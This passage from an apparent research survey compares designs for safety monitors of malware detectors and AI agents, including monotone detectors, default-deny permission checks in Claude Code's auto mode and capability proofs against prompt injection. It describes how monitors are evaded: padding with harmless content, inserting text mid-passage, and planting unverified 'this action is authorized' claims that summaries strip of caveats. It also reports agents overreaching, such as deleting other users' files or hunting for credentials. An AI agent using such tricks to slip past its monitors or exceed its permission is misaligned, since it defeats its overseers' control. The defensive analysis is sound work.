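In the most extreme test, the attacker knew the training data and added every word that the filter associated with legitimate email. The ordinary filter's detection rate dropped to 5.7%. The filter that sorted words detected 74.3%, close to what the suspicious group could achieve alone and about what the floor in the formula implies. The share of its flags that were correct also fell, to 77%, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

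### Why no other design gives the same immunity

One might hope for a cleverer detector that resists padding and still gives credit for harmless evidence. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, show why this hope is limited. They call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can turn a verdict of "malicious" into "benign". For additions, with threshold *τ*, this means

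$$
f(S)\ge\tau\;\Longrightarrow\; f(S\cup o)\ge\tau
$$

A monotone detector is robust because adding content never lowers its score, so a score that starts above the threshold stays above it. Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one by changing the features it works on. For example, if a flag counts as 1 and a clearance as 0, a robust detector's verdict is itself monotone, because additions can never turn a 1 into a 0. The underlying score may still go up and down, as long as it doesn't cross the threshold.

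If no addition can ever reverse a detector's flag, the detector must flag every larger item that contains a flagged one, including any that are harmless. A developer can reduce the number of these false positives by choosing better features, but the rule holds for every architecture.

The choice of features also determines whether a monotone classifier is robust. Gimenez and colleagues tested Windows malware detectors on a standard feature set that includes histograms, which record what proportion of a file consists of each byte value. An attacker can lower one of these proportions by adding other bytes. A neural network constrained to be monotone withstood attack on 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82% for an unconstrained network. The constraint only guaranteed that the score wouldn't fall when a feature rose, so it didn't protect against attacks that lowered features.

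They then picked 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of functions a program imports. With these features, both the monotone network and the unconstrained one withstood every attack, but the monotone network was worse at telling malware from harmless programs. It ranked a random malware sample above a random harmless program 69% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the unconstrained network. A third type of classifier, a random forest, reached 94.6% and withstood 98.5% of the attacks without any constraint. Someone who trusts the measured rates would choose the random forest. The argument for the monotone network is that its guarantee also covers additions that nobody tried in the test.

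### How MalSets preserves harmful evidence

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tried to make the guarantee practical. Their detector, MalSets, looks for Android malware. It examines an app without running it, treating it as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. The median app has 199 strings. Attackers evade such detectors by adding code from harmless apps to the malware. Adding code is safer for them than deleting it, because the malicious functions keep working.

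A standard neural network turns each string into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The researchers call each position in the resulting list a channel. Some channels tend to raise the malware score and others tend to lower it. Summing allows harmless strings to offset evidence of malware in two ways. In cancellation, added strings contribute negative numbers that lower a channel indicating malware. In accumulation, many small contributions raise a channel indicating harmlessness until it outweighs the rest, even if nothing was subtracted from the malware channels.

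MalSets takes the maximum in each channel instead of the sum. If φ(*s*) is the list of numbers for string *s*, then

$$
r_j(S)=\max_{s\in S}\varphi_j(s),\qquad r_j(S\cup o)=\max\{r_j(S),\,r_j(o)\}\;\ge\; r_j(S)
$$

The string with the highest value determines the channel, and nothing the attacker adds can lower that value, so cancellation is now impossible. Accumulation is harder because a thousand weak strings have no more effect than the strongest of them.

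This still doesn't make the detector monotone. The final layer turns the channels into a score, and if it gives a channel a negative weight, raising that channel lowers the score. MalSets therefore also requires the final weights to be non-negative:

$$
f(S)=\sum_j w_j\, r_j(S)+b,\quad w_j\ge 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(S\cup o)\ge f(S)
$$

A made-up app shows why both steps are necessary. It has two strings, one for sending paid text messages and one for reading contacts. The first contributes 3 to a malware channel M and 0 to a harmless channel H, and the second contributes 2 to M and 1 to H. The attacker adds three harmless strings, each contributing −1 to M and 4 to H. The detector flags scores of 1 or more.

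| Design | M before and after | H before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, score = M − H | 5, 2 | 1, 13 | 4, −11 |
| Maximum, score = M − H | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, −1 |
| Maximum, score = M | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Taking the maximum keeps M at 3, but in the second row the attacker still succeeds by raising H. Only the third design continues to flag the app, because it ignores H. It would therefore also ignore H in a harmless app that happened to score 3 on M.

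The same thing happened in the real detectors. In DeepDrebin, an older neural network that sums its inputs, the strongest attack cut the average share of active malware channels from 28% to 13%. In the version of MalSets without the constraint on the final layer, the attack left the malware channels unchanged but raised the share of active harmless channels from 63% to 71%, which was enough to evade detection nearly every time.

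### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google's app store, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then updated it every month with 400 newly labeled apps. Their results cover the 30 months from July 2022. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. In the strongest of five attacks, the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and chose the most effective pieces. The table gives each detector's F1 score without an attack (a combination of the share of malware detected and the share of flags that were correct, out of 100) and the share of detected malware that the detector cleared after the strongest attack.

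| Detector | F1 without an attack | Evaded by the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin made monotone | 13.1 | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 100% |
| The same trees made monotone | 23.9 | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

All the scores are low, partly because apps keep changing after the detectors' initial training, so the comparison within each pair is more informative. Making the detectors monotone, which provides the guarantee, lowered DeepDrebin's F1 by about two-thirds and MalSets' by about a fifth, from 48.1 to 38.4. MalSets' F1 still matches or slightly beats that of ordinary detectors that the attack defeats completely.

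MalSets loses less detection performance than the older design, partly because it constrains only its last step and leaves the part that interprets each string unconstrained. The older design has to make every weight non-negative, so no layer can learn that a feature points toward harmlessness. Constraining only DeepDrebin's output layer lowered its F1 to 17.5, and the strongest attack still evaded it every time.

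Second, MalSets can use every string in an app, including strings that first appeared after training, because it passes them all through a general text encoder. The other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 strings, which covers a median of 27% of an app's strings in the test period. With the fixed list, the monotone version of the same network scored 35.0 instead of 38.4.

Despite the method's name, the sign constraints provide the guarantee, and taking the maximum only improves accuracy a little. If the contributions from individual strings can't be negative, a sum with non-negative final weights is monotone too. When the researchers tested this variant, no attack evaded it either, and its F1 was 36.3.

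Whether MalSets is worth the loss of ten F1 points depends on how many malware authors attack. If evaded apps count as misses, the unconstrained version's F1 drops from 48.1 to 2.3 under the strongest attack and to between 18 and 36 under the other four. MalSets stays at 38.4 under all five. An operator whose opponents pad all their malware should prefer MalSets, but one who rarely meets padded malware would give up a good deal of detection for little benefit.

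Retraining narrows the gap here as well. In another experiment, the strongest attacker modified all malware from January 2022 on, and the modified apps entered the monthly labeling. The unconstrained version recovered to an F1 of 36.7, though about a quarter of the malware it could detect unmodified still evaded it. Its F1 was 30.3 when the attacker also tried to avoid the uncertain region from which apps are chosen for labeling. So a developer who gets prompt labels for attacked items can recover much of the loss without a monotone design. MalSets keeps its guarantee without such labels, which matters for safety monitors because their misses are among the items that nobody reviews.

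### Disguise, removal and inseparable items

The guarantee covers only additions. Malware authors can also remove or disguise the features that give their malware away. Herzog and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope and describe removing malicious features as an open problem. Spammers were disguising words two decades ago by writing "vi@gra". A monotone filter keeps any evidence it finds, but if it knows only the normal spelling, it won't count "vi@gra" as evidence.

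Monotone detectors work poorly when harmful and harmless items differ only in their harmless evidence. For example, a banking app and a piece of spyware might both read text messages and contact a server, and differ only in that the banking app also contains a known bank's login library. A monotone detector must score the banking app at least as high as the spyware, so it cannot block the spyware without also blocking the banking app. Herzog and colleagues found that 32% of malware posed this problem with the fixed list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings, and 3% with all strings. Much of the difficulty caused by ignoring harmless evidence thus came from detectors examining too little of each app to find the harmful evidence.

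Monotonicity also doesn't prevent someone from corrupting the detector's training examples by adding malicious features to harmless apps. After training, anyone who can insert suspicious content into a harmless item can cause a false alarm that no amount of harmless content will undo.

### Evidence that is expensive to fake

The view forbids credit for what an evader can add freely, but a detector can still give credit for evidence that is expensive to obtain. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) applies this principle feature by feature. Its detector for Twitter spam accounts can treat a large number of followers as a sign of harmlessness, because such accounts are expensive to buy. For features that are cheap to change, the paper defines weaker requirements than full monotonicity. One of these lets a cheap feature influence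 borderline cases but not overturn a verdict the detector would otherwise reach with high confidence.

A detector trained to provably satisfy five such requirements at once had a detection rate 5.4% lower and a false-alarm rate 0.1% higher than an unconstrained one. These losses are modest, but someone has to decide beforehand which features are difficult for an attacker to imitate, and that changes over time. For example, a polished scholarly tone may once have been hard to imitate, but a language model can now produce it with almost no effort.

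Another compromise is to guarantee robustness only against specified changes to a file. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, used the tree structure of PDF files to define a limited set of insertions and deletions, such as adding pages from harmless documents under one branch of the tree. They trained a network and then checked mathematically whether any change in the set could alter its verdict. On average across three such sets, 92.3% of malware files provably could not evade detection through those changes. The false-alarm rate was 0.56%, compared with under 0.1% for the best ordinary classifiers. Attackers who went beyond the specified changes could still succeed, but needed many more modifications. Earlier attempts to retrain malware classifiers on evasive samples had raised the false-alarm rate to as high as 85% in one case and 67% in another.

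### When an added sentence changes the meaning

The meaning of a sentence can depend on the sentences around it, whereas an Android permission means much the same whatever else is in the app. A monitor might reasonably flag the instruction "Pour the bleach into the ammonia and close the door," since the mixture gives off toxic gas. But if the instruction follows the sentence "Never do what this prankster suggested, because it could kill you," the text becomes a safety warning. A monotone monitor that flagged the instruction alone would have to flag the warning too.

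This strictness seems right when the harm lies in information the reader obtains, because further sentences don't take that information away. If the flagged passage were a working recipe for a chemical weapon, adding a warning, a refusal or a statement that the text is for educational purposes would leave the recipe just as usable.

This view fits much less well where harm depends on what the speaker is doing with the words. A newspaper that quotes a death threat isn't making one, and a teacher who lists racial slurs in a lesson on their history isn't insulting the class. In these cases the surrounding text determines whether there is any harm, and a monitor that ignores it would block a great deal of journalism, teaching and fiction. Someone trying to evade the monitor can write a fake news story around a real threat. The monitor then has to judge whether the story is genuine, which it can't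 do by applying a rule about added content.

Context can also make harmless sentences harmful. "The neighbors keep a spare key under the blue pot" and "They are away until Sunday" are each innocent alone, but together they are harmful in reply to someone planning a burglary. A monotone detector may raise its score when the second sentence arrives, but a monitor that judges each sentence alone will clear both. Anthropic's older output classifier was similarly prone to missing coded answers because it didn't read the prompt, and judging each segment alone would bring this weakness back.

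These arguments rest on examples rather than measurements. They suggest that a developer should apply the rule only to selected categories of harm, mainly dangerous instructions.

### Partial versions for language monitors

Even for dangerous instructions, a developer can't simply copy MalSets. Its proof requires each string's numbers to be computed independently of the other strings. A language model computes each word's numbers from the words around it, so added text can change the evidence before any maximum is taken. Attention makes this worse because its weights over a text sum to one. Every added passage can therefore draw attention away from the harmful one, much as added bytes lower a proportion in a file.

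Some probes come close to this view by changing how they combine the scores of individual words. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists options including the mean, the maximum and an average that gives high-scoring words more weight. The mean is easy to dilute with harmless text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that adding harmless sentences to a harmful prompt lowered a mean score from 7.86 to −3.8, below the detector's original threshold.

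The researchers first tried changing the threshold. Ordinary harmless prompts scored far lower still, at about −24, so there was room to move it to −18. The detector then caught every harmful prompt they tested, with up to 256 added sentences and a false-alarm rate of 1%. They note that filler with even lower scores than ordinary harmless text could in principle still defeat it. Their second solution was to weight each word by its own harm score:

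$$
s_{\text{pool}}=\sum_t \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_u e^{\tau s_u}}\; s_t
$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the harm score of word *t*, and *τ* sets how heavily the average weights high scores. Harmless words get almost no weight, and the combined score stayed at 57 through 256 added sentences, above the threshold of 6. This average isn't monotone, because each low-scoring word still lowers it slightly, but it approaches the maximum as *τ* grows. It protects only against added text that doesn't change the harmful words' scores. In a model that processes text from left to right, text added after the harmful words can't change their scores, but text placed before them can.

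Splitting a long text and judging the pieces is the guard-model counterpart of Jorgensen and colleagues' method. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues tested this on guards that miss harmful passages in long documents. Combined with a rule that adapts the settings to the length of the text, it improved the average performance of six guards by 22% across five benchmarks. In a related experiment, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when they hid the filler and showed the guards only the harmful passage. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead reduced detection to 24%, so the gain didn't come from the shorter input. The guards still missed about 30% of the harmful passages, and no method of this kind can catch a passage that the guard would clear on its own.

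Under certain conditions, splitting gives an exact guarantee. Suppose a monitor applies a guard *g* to every continuous stretch *W* of a text *T* up to some length *L*, and takes the highest score:

$$
F(T)=\max_{W\subseteq T,\;|W|\le L} g(W)
$$

Text added before or after *T* creates new stretches but leaves the old ones in place, so *F* can't fall, no matter how *g* works. Text inserted in the middle breaks up the old stretches, so the guarantee no longer applies. In the same way, scattered words defeated the spam filter that cut messages in half. The monitor would also flag the bleach warning, because one stretch contains the instruction without the sentence before it.

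False alarms are another problem, because each additional passage is another chance for one. If a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless document of 100 passages is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. To keep that chance at 1%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per passage. This would require a stricter threshold for flagging, which would let more harmful passages through.

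Harmless material can also weaken detection across media. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested guards on requests that combine text, images, audio and video, with a harmful component in one medium. When the number of harmless components rose from one to three and the harmful one stayed the same, one guard's detection rate fell from 79% to 60% and another's from 73% to 56%. A third guard detected 76%, 89% and 79% of requests with one, two and three harmless components, so the decline isn't inevitable. Each stage had 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but the first two guards' declines are large.

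None of these tests measured how often such methods block text that is harmless in context. The filler in *LongGuard* was neutral, so it did not turn an instruction into a warning. For guard models, there is therefore much stronger evidence for the view's benefit than for its drawback.

An agent's actions raise the same question in a more practical form. In the folder example, deleting "old" might destroy the only copy of the accounts. If the agent first copies the folder to a backup drive, the deletion becomes harmless, but a strictly monotone monitor couldn't give credit for the extra command. Giving credit would be sensible if the monitor can confirm that the backup exists and is complete. A remark that a backup exists should count for nothing, because an agent can write one whether or not it's true. Distinguishing evidence the monitor can verify from evidence anyone could have supplied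 is more useful here than distinguishing harmful from harmless content.

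## The view that clearance requires evidence of permission

A monotone monitor still clears any action it finds no harm in. Default deny, the fourth view, requires evidence that someone with the authority to permit the action has permitted it. In the folder example, it no longer matters whether the subfolder looks disposable. The user asked the agent to tidy up and never mentioned deleting "old", so the monitor doesn't clear the deletion and the agent has to ask the user.

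### An old rule of computer security

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight principles for designing computer systems that many people share. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

Their argument is about what happens when the designer makes a mistake. Suppose an administrator writes the access rules for a payroll file. If the rules list who may read it and the administrator forgets the accountant, the accountant can't open the file, complains and gets access. If the rules list who may not read it and the administrator forgets a new contractor, the contractor can read everyone's salary and no complaint reveals the error. The designer of any large system will have considered some cases badly or not at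 all, and refusing access is safer in those cases. The same reasoning applies to safety monitors, because nobody reviews the items a monitor clears, and its misses are among them.

Researchers in intrusion detection later built monitors along these lines. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, describes one for programs that run with an administrator's powers. Detectors that look for known attacks can only catch attacks on weaknesses that someone has already discovered, and such weaknesses are often subtle. Ko instead specified what each program is supposed to do and had the monitor report everything else. The prototype caught several known attacks immediately. Uppuluri and Sekar (2001), in *Experiences with specification-based intrusion detection*, tested the approach in two evaluations organized for DARPA, the US military research agency. They found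 that it detected both known and unknown attacks with very few false alarms, and that the specifications took only modest effort to write.

Those results may not carry over to AI agents. A program that delivers mail does the same job every day, so an expert can specify its behavior once. A coding agent's job changes with every request, and often the only specification is what the user typed.

### How auto mode decides what the user permitted

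Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, is a detailed attempt to apply the rule to such an agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default.

Many actions never reach the monitor. A fixed allowlist covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, and users can add other permissions. Edits to files inside the project also skip the monitor, since the user can review them with version control. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

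The software ignores a user's own permissions if they are broad enough to let any code run, such as a rule that allows every Python command. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, and most of these rules amounted to permission for arbitrary code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Default deny usually has this problem when a person has to grant each permission, because people who tire of the prompts approve everything in advance. Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes the principle that protection must be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine.

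For each action that reaches it, the monitor first applies more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from unknown sources and skipping review. It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares. Finally, it checks whether the user authorized the action. The instructions apply default deny at this step, so whatever the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" authorizes nothing. If an agent runs into a login error and starts searching the machine for other credentials, the monitor should block it, because a user who asks for a result hasn't authorized every means of getting it.

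By default, the monitor trusts only the code repository the user is working in. Anthropic lets organizations mark other repositories, storage locations and domains as trusted. Explicit prohibitions apply before the monitor runs, so a mistaken clearance can't override them.

Anthropic also tried changing the monitor's inputs, which were otherwise the user's messages and the agent's commands. Adding the agent's remarks and the results of its commands made the monitor worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the commands produced the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

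When one agent hands a task to another, the instruction appears in the second agent's record where a user's message would normally be, so everything the second agent does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has the monitor check the task when the first agent delegates it, while it is still recognizable as that agent's choice.

The fast first stage of auto mode does not fully apply default deny. It receives the same instructions about permission as the slower stage, but nobody can tell from its yes-or-no answer whether it cleared a command because of something the user wrote or because the command looked ordinary. A strict version would have to identify the message that permits an action before clearing it, which would take far more computation on routine work.

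### What 52 cases can show

The full monitor's 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 real cases of overreach. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 8% to 30%, with a 2.5% risk of error at each end. (The upper bound of 28% given earlier is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk at that end.) A clearance therefore cuts the odds of harm to somewhere between a twelfth and a third of their previous value. The 0.4% false-alarm rate was measured on 10,000 commands, so its interval is much narrower, about 0.3% to 0.5%.

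The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the 52 cases. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to detect.

In the August 2026 comparison with paid testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The danger was visible in the commands themselves, so they are a poor test of whether the monitor can tell what a user has consented to.

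Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference could reflect who uses each mode and for what work.

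These comparisons are a good reason to replace a tired human approver with auto mode. They are less relevant to Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for preferring refusals, which was that somebody notices them. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job. The user takes over only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the user may never learn that the monitor was wrong about what is permitted.

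### Requests that don't state their limits

A default-deny monitor needs a permission to compare each action with, and ordinary requests often don't contain one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the monitors in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a reference answer defining which objects the agent could change. During the original runs, the monitors approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond those limits.

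In a typical case, the user asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The agent included another person's files, and the monitor approved. The reference answer allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

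The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its limits. For example, the agent could delete only files that were in a certain environment, owned by a certain person and part of a certain component. The monitors judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the sentence. The last two columns of the table give the factor by which a clearance multiplied the odds that an action was out of bounds.

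| Monitor | Miss rate, original → limits stated | False-alarm rate, original → limits stated | Odds multiplier, original | Odds multiplier, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | 1.02 | 0.21–0.27 |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | 1.13 | 0.20 |

On these tasks, a clearance was worthless as evidence with the original requests but became good evidence when the limits were stated. The multipliers slightly above 1 for the original requests are within the margin of error, because there were only 24, 84 and 35 out-of-bounds actions for the three monitors.

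It is fair to count the violation of an unstated rule as a miss when a monitor requires evidence of permission, though arguably not when it looks for harm. The user never said that other people's files could be deleted, so under default deny the monitor should have refused. These monitors instead treated a related request as permission for whatever the agent had picked. Refusing every vague request would not be a good policy either, because the monitors were already blocking up to 42% of actions that were within bounds.

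A stronger model couldn't solve this, because the information was missing from the input. Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code a stronger monitor, and misses barely changed or rose slightly. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the software treats as a block. The stronger model's false alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

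Facts about the files didn't help by themselves either. The fact that a file belongs to someone else is useful only if the monitor can also determine whether this matters. When the researchers ran the same procedure with nine models, the miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 59% when the monitor also received command results and details such as each file's owner. When the limits were stated, the miss rate was 9% without these facts and 1% with them.

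When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs. This is the best case, though, because the sentences came from the reference answers. A real user would have to think of the relevant limit beforehand, and users who forget that a folder contains a colleague's files need the monitor most.

### When a claim of permission becomes a cue

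The main objection to default deny is that a monitor can accept evidence that only resembles permission. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from such "approval-shaped evidence", which included vaguely worded requests and the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

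Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how little monitors need to be told about authorization before they approve an action. The study used 40 actions that would be acceptable with verified authorization but not without it, such as giving a contractor access to a data dashboard. Monitors received each action in four versions. One version made no claim about authorization. The other three included the statement "this action is authorized", either marked as an unverified assertion by a planning agent, left unmarked, or labeled "VERIFIED". The table shows how often six of the eleven monitors approved each version.

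| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim without marking | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

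Removing the marking changed the first four monitors' verdicts from a warning to an approval. The last two approved almost everything that contained the word "authorized", even when the same sentence said that nobody had checked. None of the six treated a claim marked as verified much differently from a bare claim. Even the verified label was only text that an agent or an attacker could have typed.

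A claim's "unverified" marking can disappear without an attacker. Agents often pass work along in summaries and stored notes, and Hu found that models compressing notes for storage dropped the marking in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, while summarizers dropped it in 10% to 13%. In a complete chain of summarizer, memory and monitor, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the marking was intact. A more faithful summarizer preserved the wording in 98% of cases, but the two monitors retested with it still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to state the authorization first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

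Keeping the marking also made monitors reject more safe requests. Llama-3.1-8B approved 70% of 16 safe requests when the marking was missing and only 40% when it was present. In the experiment with the complete chain, monitors rejected between 47% and 100% of the safe requests when they received the marking, and none after the chain had removed it. The marking made these monitors more likely to reject any request, but no better at telling safe requests from risky ones.

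Telling the monitors to accept only verified authorization didn't work reliably. It eliminated the effect in two models and made it worse in another. With this instruction, Llama-3.1-8B also rejected many safe requests whose authorization was marked as verified.

Most of these monitors are small open models, and Hu wrote the 40 actions by hand, so the percentages don't predict how a commercial product would behave. Auto mode also has some protection because its monitor never receives the agent's own claims. But as in Ray's result with claims of administrator approval, a monitor checking for evidence of permission accepted a sentence that merely resembled it.

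### What a permission would have to prove

A permission supports a clearance only if it comes from someone entitled to give it, covers this action, still applies, and would have been hard to fake. In computer security, a capability meets the last condition. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access a particular object. The operating system issues the ticket, so a program can't create one by asserting that it has permission. For the same reason, Hu recommends that agent systems store authorization as structured data attached to a specific claim, so that the monitor can read it directly instead of inferring it from prose. Hu did not build such a system.

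Formal work on capability monitors shows how exact the other conditions have to be. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies agents whose plan is fixed before they read any untrusted material. To determine whether instructions planted in that material can make the agent leak the user's data, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing through it that they couldn't learn through the reference agent. A computer checked the proofs.

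In one example, Alice's agent reads her email and sends replies that she approves. Suppose her approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. An attacker's email tells the agent to send Alice's private data, and the agent tries to do so after she approves a reply but before that reply is sent. The monitor lets the private data out because her approval hasn't been used yet. It then blocks her real reply because the approval is used up.

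If Alice's approval covers only the exact text of her reply, the attacker gets no message that she hadn't approved. But an attacker who can see when messages arrive might still learn something about the private data. If that data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the injected command sends it one step early, and the attacker can infer the match from the timing.

Timing also matters when a monitor withdraws permissions. Dongol proves that if the monitor permanently revokes every tool an attacker could misuse when the agent first reads untrusted material, planted instructions leak nothing to an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single action and that the agent's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. If the monitor revokes the tools later, the agent can send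 data before then. But an agent that loses its email tool this way can't reply to the message it has just read.

These proofs cover leaks but not destructive actions, and they exclude agents that choose each step as they go, as coding agents usually do. As Dongol notes, a monitor that denies everything is trivially secure under this definition, so a developer has to check separately whether the agent can still complete its tasks.

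Even exact approval of a command may not cover everything the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also replaced a source file with a comment, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The tools' names didn't indicate these effects, and at least one tool was a compiled program whose code a monitor can't easily read. The paper proposes running the command in an isolated environment first and giving the monitor a short report of what changed. With that report, the monitor blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each job. The monitor took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. In the folder example, the report would list the files that the deletion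 destroys, and the monitor could check whether the user had agreed to lose them.

### Blocking only what is demonstrably dangerous

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, defends the opposite of default deny, requiring evidence to refuse an action rather than to clear it. AgentTrust can allow an action, allow it with a warning, hold it for human review or block it. It blocks only actions that it can positively justify as dangerous, so a mistake about harmless work takes some of the user's attention but never makes the work impossible.

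In simulated streams totaling 45,000 actions, the system blocked no harmless action. But the streams replay recorded verdicts from three much smaller test collections, so they don't amount to 45,000 independent tests. The collections contain about 380 harmless actions in total, and with no blocks among them, the 95% upper bound on the rate of blocking harmless actions is about 0.8%. This rate also excludes harmless actions that the system held for review. An agent may wait hours for a person to return and review an action, which can feel much like a block to the user.

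*AgentTrust* also contains some of the best evidence for Saltzer and Schroeder's argument. On a new collection of 189 realistic actions, the system's 170 fixed rules against known dangers let through 52.9% of the dangerous ones. Yang then wrote more rules with similar cases available for reference, and 33.3% still got through. Accuracy didn't improve in three categories, including database commands and software installation. A strong language model judging the same actions missed 4.6% of the dangerous ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

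The fixed rules failed where a harmless and a harmful action look alike. A thief and an engineer debugging a server can type the same command to read a stored password. Lists of permissions have this weakness too. If an organization approves a storage service for uploads, a rule that checks only the destination will also clear an attacker's upload of stolen data to that service. To tell such actions apart, a monitor needs to know who asked for the action and what they wanted, which is the evidence it must look for under default deny.

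The choice between the two defaults therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Few people would want to justify every edit to a file they can restore in seconds, and auto mode doesn't require them to. Deleting the only copy of last year's accounts is different, because a warning that appears while the command runs comes too late.

### Harms that nobody can authorize

Default deny suits actions because the thing acted on usually has an owner who can give permission. A file's owner, for example, can agree to its deletion. For many harms from free text, no one can give that permission. If a user asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, permission from the user, an employer or a supervisor doesn't make the instructions safe to hand out, because the people at risk aren't part of the conversation and can't consent.

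In such cases, looking for permission can make a monitor worse. Hu added claims of authorization to 754 harmful prompts from *WildGuard*'s benchmark and gave them to nine open models acting as monitors. Average approval rose from 15.6% with no claim to 29.8% with an unsupported claim and 36.5% with a claim labeled as verified. For many kinds of harmful request, the monitors should have ignored the claim. Anthropic similarly designed auto mode's monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request. Users who want to send them must run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

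Some harms in text involve a permission that can be checked. Whether an advertisement may use an actor's face or voice depends on what the actor agreed to, and whether an assistant may quote a medical record depends on who is asking. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) proposes a test for the first case, in which a model must allow a use, block it or request verification. The test separately measures how often models confuse proof of where material came from with permission to use it. In cases like these, the evidence of permission is usually in a contract or an access record, so a guard model that reads only the text can't find it.

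For most other writing, such as a poem or a question about history, a monitor has no comparable authorization to look up. A developer could list permitted topics, but a permitted topic is only a sign that a request is probably harmless. For example, a question about how investigators trace a fire falls under a permitted topic even when an arsonist asks it.

Actions can raise the same difficulty, because many rules about them concern content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated how many of the security rules that developers write in plain language for Claude Code could be enforced by the product's built-in permission settings. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, but only 35% of the matches it reported held up against human labels, so the true figure is probably closer to 6%. No setting can enforce the rule "never commit secrets", which forbids putting passwords and keys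 in the project's permanent history. A user who asks an agent to commit the day's changes has clearly permitted the commit, but the monitor still has to read the files to find out whether any of them contains a password.

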